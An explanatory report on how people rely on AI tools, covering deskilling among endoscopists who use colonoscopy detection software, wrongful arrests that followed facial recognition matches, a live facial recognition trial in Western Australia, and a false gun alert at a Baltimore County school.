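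Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of about 28 years. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of the ACCEPT trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

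The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
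| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

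Endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, but when they found any, they found as many as before, 1.9 on average. They did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, but these were too rare for a small change to show.

The detection rate on days with AI was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, a gap that could be due to chance. It was still lower than before the software arrived. The three rates are consistent with two explanations. The endoscopists may have lost some skill, in which case the software made up for only about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection on both kinds of day, with the software helping a little.

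### Other explanations for the fall

The endoscopists were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies included in the study compared with 795 from the first. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier endoscopists may withdraw the camera faster and miss more, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not check directly whether the endoscopists were working faster.

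The earlier numbers are also surprisingly similar across the four centres, at 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies. If the researchers stopped collecting data at about 200 per centre, the increase in workload may be smaller than it looks.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI. Even perfect random assignment would have made the two later groups comparable only with each other, not with patients from the previous autumn. Sánchez adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

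The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so a drop of five percentage points in the share of older patients would by itself lower the detection rate by about one point. The adjustment for age should have removed most of this effect, though it only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

The fall also varied greatly between centres.

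| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be about 4.5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The five female endoscopists accounted for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Nobody has offered a good reason why software should affect women more, so the difference may have more to do with where they worked or how high their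 rates were at the start.

### How working with AI might weaken detection

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who grow used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, but they did not measure these changes. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy video when the AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

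In one of the letters the journal published in response, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret the eye-tracking result as a sign that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically. They add that current devices don't warn endoscopists who withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the bowel wall unseen.

Both experiments tested people who had AI or expected it, but an endoscopist working a day without AI has no marks to wait for. These mechanisms can explain the Polish result only if a habit from days with AI carried over to days without it. That seems more plausible than losing, within three months, an ability built up over decades, and a habit might also be quicker to reverse.

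In another letter, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". When software reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish figures show little benefit from any such shift, since detection with the software on was no higher than before the software was introduced.

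A comment quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious in their reply to the letters. They described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which the study's detection rate did not include. These lesions look quite different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to detect.

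### What the result would mean for trials of the software

Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate the benefit of AI. If the endoscopists had already worked with AI, their unaided performance may have declined, which would widen the gap.

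Their figures show how this could happen. The software appears to have raised detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with days without AI in the same months, but detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than in the months before it arrived. Zhou objects that nobody can apply this argument to the earlier trials without checking whether the endoscopists in each one had used AI before.

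Results outside those trials have been less favourable. A three-month test at Stanford found adenoma detection rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the endoscopy unit did not keep the system. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no significant gain in a randomised trial at expert centres. The patients had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

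It is also uncertain whether the additional detections prevent cancer. In 22 of the trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the share of patients found to have advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025 because there was so little evidence of its effect on cancer and deaths. If AI mainly helps endoscopists find small adenomas, and they mainly miss small adenomas after getting used to it, both the benefit and the harm to patients may be modest.

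### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish study.

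| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit would correspond to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss of about five percentage points.

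Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect on the Polish endoscopists may have been temporary, because they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The measures also differed, so a decline limited to adenomas smaller than 5 mm could have lowered the Polish rate without affecting the Norwegian one. Since the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, they may never have relied on it much.

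A Japanese study makes the first of these explanations less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported on a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so endoscopists worked both with and without it for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, and their detection without AI did not decline. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even without AI, and the others stayed about the same.

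The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises after each success and falls after each failure. In a simple version with a target detection rate of 25%, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and one that finds none subtracts 0.25. The total stays level if the endoscopist meets the target and climbs if she exceeds it. A chart of this total shows when performance changes, but not why. Over three years, endoscopists may improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss caused by the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

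*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) highlights a more worrying result in the same data. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in two matched groups of 2,356 patients. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured. This reply is plausible, but the second point also weakens the study's reassuring result, which depends on the groups being similar.

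A trial could avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning endoscopists, rather than days, to work with or without AI for several months, and then testing everyone without it. Changes in season, workload or patients would affect both groups alike, and the control group would show how much people improve through practice alone. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work both with and without AI.

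### Trainees who learn with AI

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced endoscopist can lose. Vaishya and Vaish describe a surgical resident who becomes good at checking the software's answer without learning to produce one. A trainee might also learn the software's errors, for example by coming to regard a kind of polyp as normal tissue because the software seldom marks it. But working with AI may also improve a trainee's skills. *Upskilling or deskilling?*, a 2025 study of AI-supported training for radiology residents, mentions both possibilities in its title.

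To detect a loss of skill, researchers need to know how well the same person did before working with AI. To find out whether trainees have failed to learn something, researchers need to compare them with people who trained without AI. Errors learned from the software would show up only on the kinds of image that it gets wrong, so a good average score could hide them.

For the second comparison, Orzeszko and colleagues compared six new endoscopists in Poland. Three had trained with the same detection software that the four Polish centres used, and three had trained without it. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without AI after training.

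| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesion detection rate | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Those who had trained with AI did better on both detection measures. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The longer withdrawal time would fit this explanation, though 38% of withdrawal times were missing. The result for sessile lesions is some evidence against the worry that trainees will learn to miss flat polyps.

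The study had only three endoscopists in each group, and having 6,000 patients does not make up for that. If endoscopists' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the averages of two random groups of three has a standard deviation of *s* × √(2/3). If *s* is 5 percentage points, that is about 4 points, so a 5-point gap could easily arise because one group happened to include better endoscopists. The study was also retrospective, and the trainees may have differed before they began.

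The inexperienced Norwegians, who had already done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, neither lost skill nor kept a clear benefit once they no longer had the software. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which came on average about 17 months after the first. A trainee would normally improve in that time, so the software could have done some harm even if their rate stayed the same.

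### Practising without AI

Several of these authors recommend regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine practice or simulation with the software off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees, along with specific teaching on serrated polyps. Vaishya and Vaish propose "AI-off" assessments for surgeons, drawing on aviation, where American regulators tell airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills.

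Days without AI may not be enough to prevent the loss of skill. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of the later colonoscopies in their study without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. The Japanese endoscopists also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, but their detection did not fall. Neither study tested practice without AI as a remedy, because neither had a comparison group that used AI all the time.

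Practice might help more if endoscopists learned what they had missed, as airport screeners do in training. An endoscopist can learn from a pathologist whether a polyp she removed was an adenoma, but she usually has no way to find out about polyps she never saw. Recorded videos with known polyps could provide that feedback, though they would test only whether she notices a polyp on the screen, not how well she steers the camera.

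Reading without AI first has been tested more directly, but the experiment with veterinary radiologists measured how much they relied on the AI, not whether they kept their skills. The method is also harder to use in colonoscopy, where the AI's box can appear almost as soon as the polyp does. An endoscopist would have to inspect each stretch of bowel twice or use software that delayed its marks.

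Separate records would help a hospital notice a decline, but only slowly. It would need about 820 of one endoscopist's unaided colonoscopies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before the software arrived and 34 afterwards. A hospital could collect enough colonoscopies sooner by combining all its endoscopists' results, but it could not then tell which of them needed more practice.

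## Police arrests made on a facial recognition match

A detective may not be able to check a facial recognition match as quickly as an endoscopist can inspect a spot marked by colonoscopy software. The person matched may live a thousand miles away, and if the match is wrong, the detective may not find out until that person has spent months in jail.

### How a search produces a name

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In a live system, cameras compare passers-by with a list of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, an investigator tries to identify an unknown person from a picture, called the probe image.

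A retrospective search is one-to-many. The software converts the probe image into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then compares this template with that of every photograph in the gallery, a collection that may hold mugshots or pictures from social media. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the investigator receives the photographs with the highest scores.

A facial recognition search always ranks someone first, even if the gallery has no picture of the culprit. A minimum score can leave the list empty, but only if no innocent person's photograph exceeds it. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) quotes a lawsuit's point that when the culprit isn't in the gallery, all the candidates are "necessarily incorrect".

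Suppose an investigator runs 100 searches with no minimum score. The culprit is in the gallery in 60 of them, and the software ranks him first in 95% of those 60. The first name is then right in 57 searches and wrong in 43, and even with perfect software it would be right in only 60.

A wrong first candidate will usually look like the culprit, because the software ranks people by resemblance. The resemblance also tends to be closer in a larger gallery. If each innocent person has a probability *f* of scoring above a certain level, then in a gallery of *N* innocent people

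probability that at least one scores above it = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

If *f* is one in a million, this probability is about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 people, 63% for a million, and almost 100% for ten million. The best match among ten million strangers will therefore almost always have a score that would be remarkable for someone the police already suspected.

Police and reporters often express the score as a percentage, such as "an 85% match". The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida called it "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. But the score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, which also depends on the size of the gallery and whether the culprit is in it.

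The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project made the same point about scores in a brief about a disputed arrest in Reno, Nevada. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* accepts that point but disputes other claims in the brief. The article also cites a sworn declaration by a former guard at the casino where the arrest began, who said he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%.

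### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to withdraw money from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI's facial recognition software, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

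Fargo's police sought charges against Lipps, who says in her lawsuit that West Fargo's police looked at the same result and did not. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs from the banks. He explained that the picture on a fake ID may not show the person using it. So even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card.

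Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the detective seems to have relied on the match and on a comparison with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. This comparison had little chance of exposing a mistake, because the software had selected Lipps for her resemblance to the woman on the card. Comparing her with the surveillance footage would have been a better test. Lipps says her face, build and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the footage. She also says no witness from the banks identified her, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

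US Marshals arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting. She faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer in North Dakota produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges on December 24, the day she left jail.

News reports say Lipps spent four, five or six months in jail, and some give more than one of these figures. She was held from July 14 to December 24, which is 163 days, or a little over five months. On a fundraising page quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, Lipps wrote that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, which leaves about 55 days for the journey to North Dakota and jail there. The wrong match may not explain all 163 days, because Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned probation violations in unrelated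 matters.

Zibolski acknowledged errors in March 2026. His department stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of facial recognition leads. He had earlier pointed out that prosecutors also thought there was enough evidence to charge Lipps. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that she is now suing the city and the detective. The city has declined to comment on the lawsuit, and her account of what the detective did and failed to do remains an allegation.

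### Jalil Richardson and the two witnesses

In Jacksonville, more people checked the match before and after the arrest. In April 2025, a man reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. A patrol officer ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match.

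The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo lineup. The buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, did the same at a separate time. A judge signed an arrest warrant. After the arrest, a second judge held a hearing, where Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. The judge found probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest. The sheriff's office described these steps in a statement that Action News Jax published in *JSO*.

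Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer produced his timesheets. By then he had spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office objects to calling this a misidentification by AI. It says facial recognition was one tool among many, and that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. The objection is partly fair, since officers did look for confirmation and both witnesses picked Richardson. But his photograph was in the set they chose from only because the software had flagged him as similar to the seller.

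### Why a lineup pick is not an independent check

In a photo lineup, a witness looks at the suspect's photo alongside photos of fillers, who are people known to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler. The police can take that mistake as a sign that their suspect may be the wrong person.

Facial recognition weakens this safeguard because it selects suspects who look like the culprit. In a lawsuit quoted by Reason, Robert Dillon, another man arrested after a search in Jacksonville, also argues that police choose fillers who resemble the suspect rather than the culprit. An innocent suspect may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

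Bayes' rule, which Agarwal and colleagues used as a benchmark for radiologists, illustrates the difference. The figures below are invented and assume a 50% chance of guilt before the lineup and a witness who picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

| | Innocent suspect would be an ordinary stranger | Innocent suspect would be a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the witness picks an innocent suspect | 5% | 40% |
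| Likelihood ratio of a pick | 12 | 1.5 |
| Probability of guilt after one pick | 92% | 60% |
| Probability of guilt after two independent picks | 99% | 69% |

Even 69% is probably too high, because two witnesses who saw the same man are likely to mistake the same lookalike for him. The identification at Richardson's hearing added even less, because the buyer had already seen Richardson's photograph in the lineup and may have recognised him from that.

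Records of where a suspect was do not have this weakness, because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like. Police in Dillon's case had some evidence of this kind before they arrested him. They were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The software returned Dillon as a 93% match, and a restaurant employee picked him from a lineup. The employee had described the culprit as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away, and a search of licence plate readers found no record of his vehicles in the area.

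ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer omitted the licence plate search, Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the probe image from his warrant application. If so, the judge could not weigh them against the match.

### How well people compare faces

An investigator who receives a list of candidates still has to decide whether any of them is the person in the probe image. David White and colleagues (2015) tested this step in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using lists that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's.

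Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than both groups but still made many errors. Daily practice may help so little because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, whereas airport screeners are told at once when they miss a fictional gun.

Telling people what the software decided can also change how similar two faces seem to them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale. Computer and human labels had the same influence, although the volunteers trusted people less than computers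 to identify faces.

The labels did not affect how well volunteers distinguished matching pairs from non-matching ones. In the terms of signal detection theory, their sensitivity stayed the same and their criterion moved. A detective who knows that the software has found a match may therefore examine the photographs as carefully as ever, yet need less resemblance to agree. (The pull of a number on the pathologists' estimates of tumour cells was similar.)

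More recent experiments found both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock gave people decisions from a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. With its help, people compared faces more accurately than they did alone, but less accurately than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its mistakes, even on pairs that most people judge correctly without help.

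Combining separate judgements by examiners and algorithms gave the best results. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues had facial examiners and algorithms rate the same difficult pairs of photographs. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners did not see the algorithm's ratings, so its mistakes could not influence them.

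A police department could copy part of this arrangement by sending the photographs to a trained examiner without the score or the detective's opinion. EU law requires two people to verify matches from some biometric systems, and the second check would be more useful if neither person knew the other's answer.

But the researchers chose the pairs in Phillips's experiment, whereas in a police search the software has already picked the candidate from a large gallery. The examiner is looking at this face only because it scored high, so adding the score to her rating would count the same evidence twice. Even an excellent examiner could confirm only that two photographs appear to show the same person, which in Lipps's case would not have established who was using the card.

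### How many wrongful arrests are known

Reason reports that by June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom American police had arrested since 2019 because of wrong facial recognition results. Dillon and Richardson are among them. In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research organisation, put the number of known cases at 16 or more.

The ACLU takes a side in this debate as well as supplying figures for it. It represents Dillon (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026) and has filed briefs in other cases. Its descriptions of police conduct are therefore worth checking, but other evidence often supports the arrested person's innocence. In Jacksonville, for example, prosecutors acknowledged that the software had helped produce the wrong suspect in Dillon's and Richardson's cases.

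The count is more likely too low than too high. A case becomes known only if someone outside the police learns that officers used the software, and an ACLU lawyer has said that they sometimes deliberately leave it out of their notes.

An error rate can't be calculated from the count, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a search. British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on their national database, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*.

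Police and digital rights advocates also disagree about who bears the risk. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of the people wrongly arrested were people of colour, and that Black people were the largest group. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office rejects any assumption that the technology discriminates by skin tone. The known cases can't show whether it does, because police may search for some groups more often than others. However, Eurasia Review notes that tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that accuracy varies with the algorithm, the conditions and the demographic group.

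### Western Australia and the choice of denominator

Live systems produce better statistics because police can count both the faces scanned and the alerts. From June 22 to October 31, 2026, police in Western Australia used cameras on or near marked vehicles to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, registered sex offenders and others. The final figures come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, and the interim figures come from Eurasia Review.

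| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police published wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by who is not on the list. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is thousands of times higher. Over the whole trial, about one alert in 32 was wrong.

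An error rate calculated over every face in the gallery can make almost any search look accurate. If an investigator searches ten million photographs and the software returns one wrong name, it has made an error on 0.00001% of the faces and on 100% of the names it returned.

Even so, an alert that is right 97% of the time is far more reliable than those in the breast-screening example, where about one in twenty was right. The Western Australian police set a high threshold, and an officer could check an alert by speaking to the person. Under the trial's rules, an alert alone was not grounds for an arrest. Police made 122 arrests during the trial. Officers spoke to each person flagged by mistake, but the police commissioner said none of them were arrested, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*.

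The share of alerts that were wrong, 3.1% in this trial, might differ elsewhere. The trial produced about 205 correct alerts and 6.5 wrong ones per million faces. If a tenth as many people on the list walked past the cameras, and the system made mistakes at the same rate, there would be about 20 correct alerts and still 6.5 wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of the alerts would be wrong. The published figures also omit false negatives, the people on the list who walked past without triggering an alert.

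### Rules that require independent evidence

Policies that treat a match as "only a lead" have not been enough to prevent wrongful arrests. West Fargo's policy prohibited officers from relying on facial recognition alone, and Clearview requires its customers to acknowledge that its results are not definitive. Such policies do not specify what other evidence an officer needs, so an officer may believe that looking at a driving licence photograph is enough.

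Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition search, and the city settled his lawsuit in 2024. The settlement bars police from holding a lineup based only on a facial recognition lead, and from seeking an arrest warrant based only on such a lead and the resulting lineup identification. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it.

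Eurasia Review proposes testing a case by removing the software's suggestion from the file and seeing what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime. By Lipps's account, nothing would remain. In Richardson's case, the test would also exclude the two identifications, because the lineups depended on the search. The sheriff's office also mentions "other evidence" but doesn't describe any in its statement.

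The rule will sometimes keep police from arresting a guilty person, because they will have a correct match and a correct identification but no other evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. In Lipps's and Richardson's cases, at least, bank records or timesheets that could have cleared them existed before the arrest.

American courts have not gone as far as Detroit. In February 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition had produced her name, and the victim had picked her from a lineup. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief that an identification based only on a facial recognition result is inherently suggestive. In August 2025, a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit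 police*). The judge held that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

Police in one Kentucky case did not use a lineup. In August 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a fake Texas driving licence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear surveillance image of him through facial recognition. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial, the software returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that both belonged to Osorio, but his reasons are not on record.

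In the sworn complaint that led to the warrant, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the man in the video. In the images in the court file, the two men had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and he was in custody until January 24. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

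Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked the court to rule in his favour without hearing evidence. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide it, because at this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's version of the facts was true.

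The two decisions are compatible because the victim identified Woodruff, whereas Osorio's case had no witness identification. Neither decision bars an officer from corroborating a match by showing the lookalike's photograph to a witness, which Detroit's settlement no longer allows. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

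## A school gun alert that three reviewers cancelled

A closer check of the facial recognition match might have spared Angela Lipps five months in jail. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three officials did check a false gun alert on October 20, 2025, and rejected it within about two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed four students.

The alert came from Omnilert, a company whose software searches security camera footage for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains how the district meant to handle such alerts. Trained staff in its safety department look at each one and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

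### The evening of October 20

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Shortly before 7:04 p.m., the software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The students later alleged in a lawsuit that the alert had a confidence score of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

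Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first. Company spokesman Blake Mitchell said the team verified and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The times below come from the district, except the dispatch time, which comes from the lawsuit.

| Time | Who | What they did | What they had to go on |
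|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's monitoring team | Sent the alert to 15 people, 5 in the school system and 10 in the police department | The flagged image |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant | Cancelled the alert | The alert and its images |
| 7:17 | Kenwood's principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | The image and video, but not the cancellation, which she had missed |
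| After 7:17 | The school resource officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours | The principal's message and, the students say, a screenshot |
| 7:21 | County police | Dispatched officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 | The first officer | Arrived at the school | The same report and, the students say, the picture |

At least six police cars came. The students say that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four of them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. Three minutes after the stop, officers noticed the Doritos bag in a bin and worked out what had happened, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*. One officer told the students that "AI is not the best".

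### What the principal saw and what she was supposed to do

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert in a text message on her phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

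She also seems to have doubted that the object was a weapon. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, she wrote to the school officer that it "might not" be one. The police description of the call didn't mention her doubt. It is unclear whether the school officer or the precinct left it out.

This case is a poor example of simple automation bias, because the principal looked at the evidence herself, was unsure and asked somebody else to deal with it. The alert still influenced her, since without it she would have had no reason to contact an officer about Allen. But her main disadvantage was that she was still considering a question three better-placed people had answered eleven minutes earlier.

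The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that she had video and photographs and "still overrides the cancellation". She would have had to know about the cancellation to override it, and according to the Inspector General, she did not. Which account is right also affects the remedy, because a more visible cancellation notice would help only someone who had missed the first one.

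The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer, then clarified within days that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. If the spokesperson could be mistaken about the rule, a principal might easily be too.

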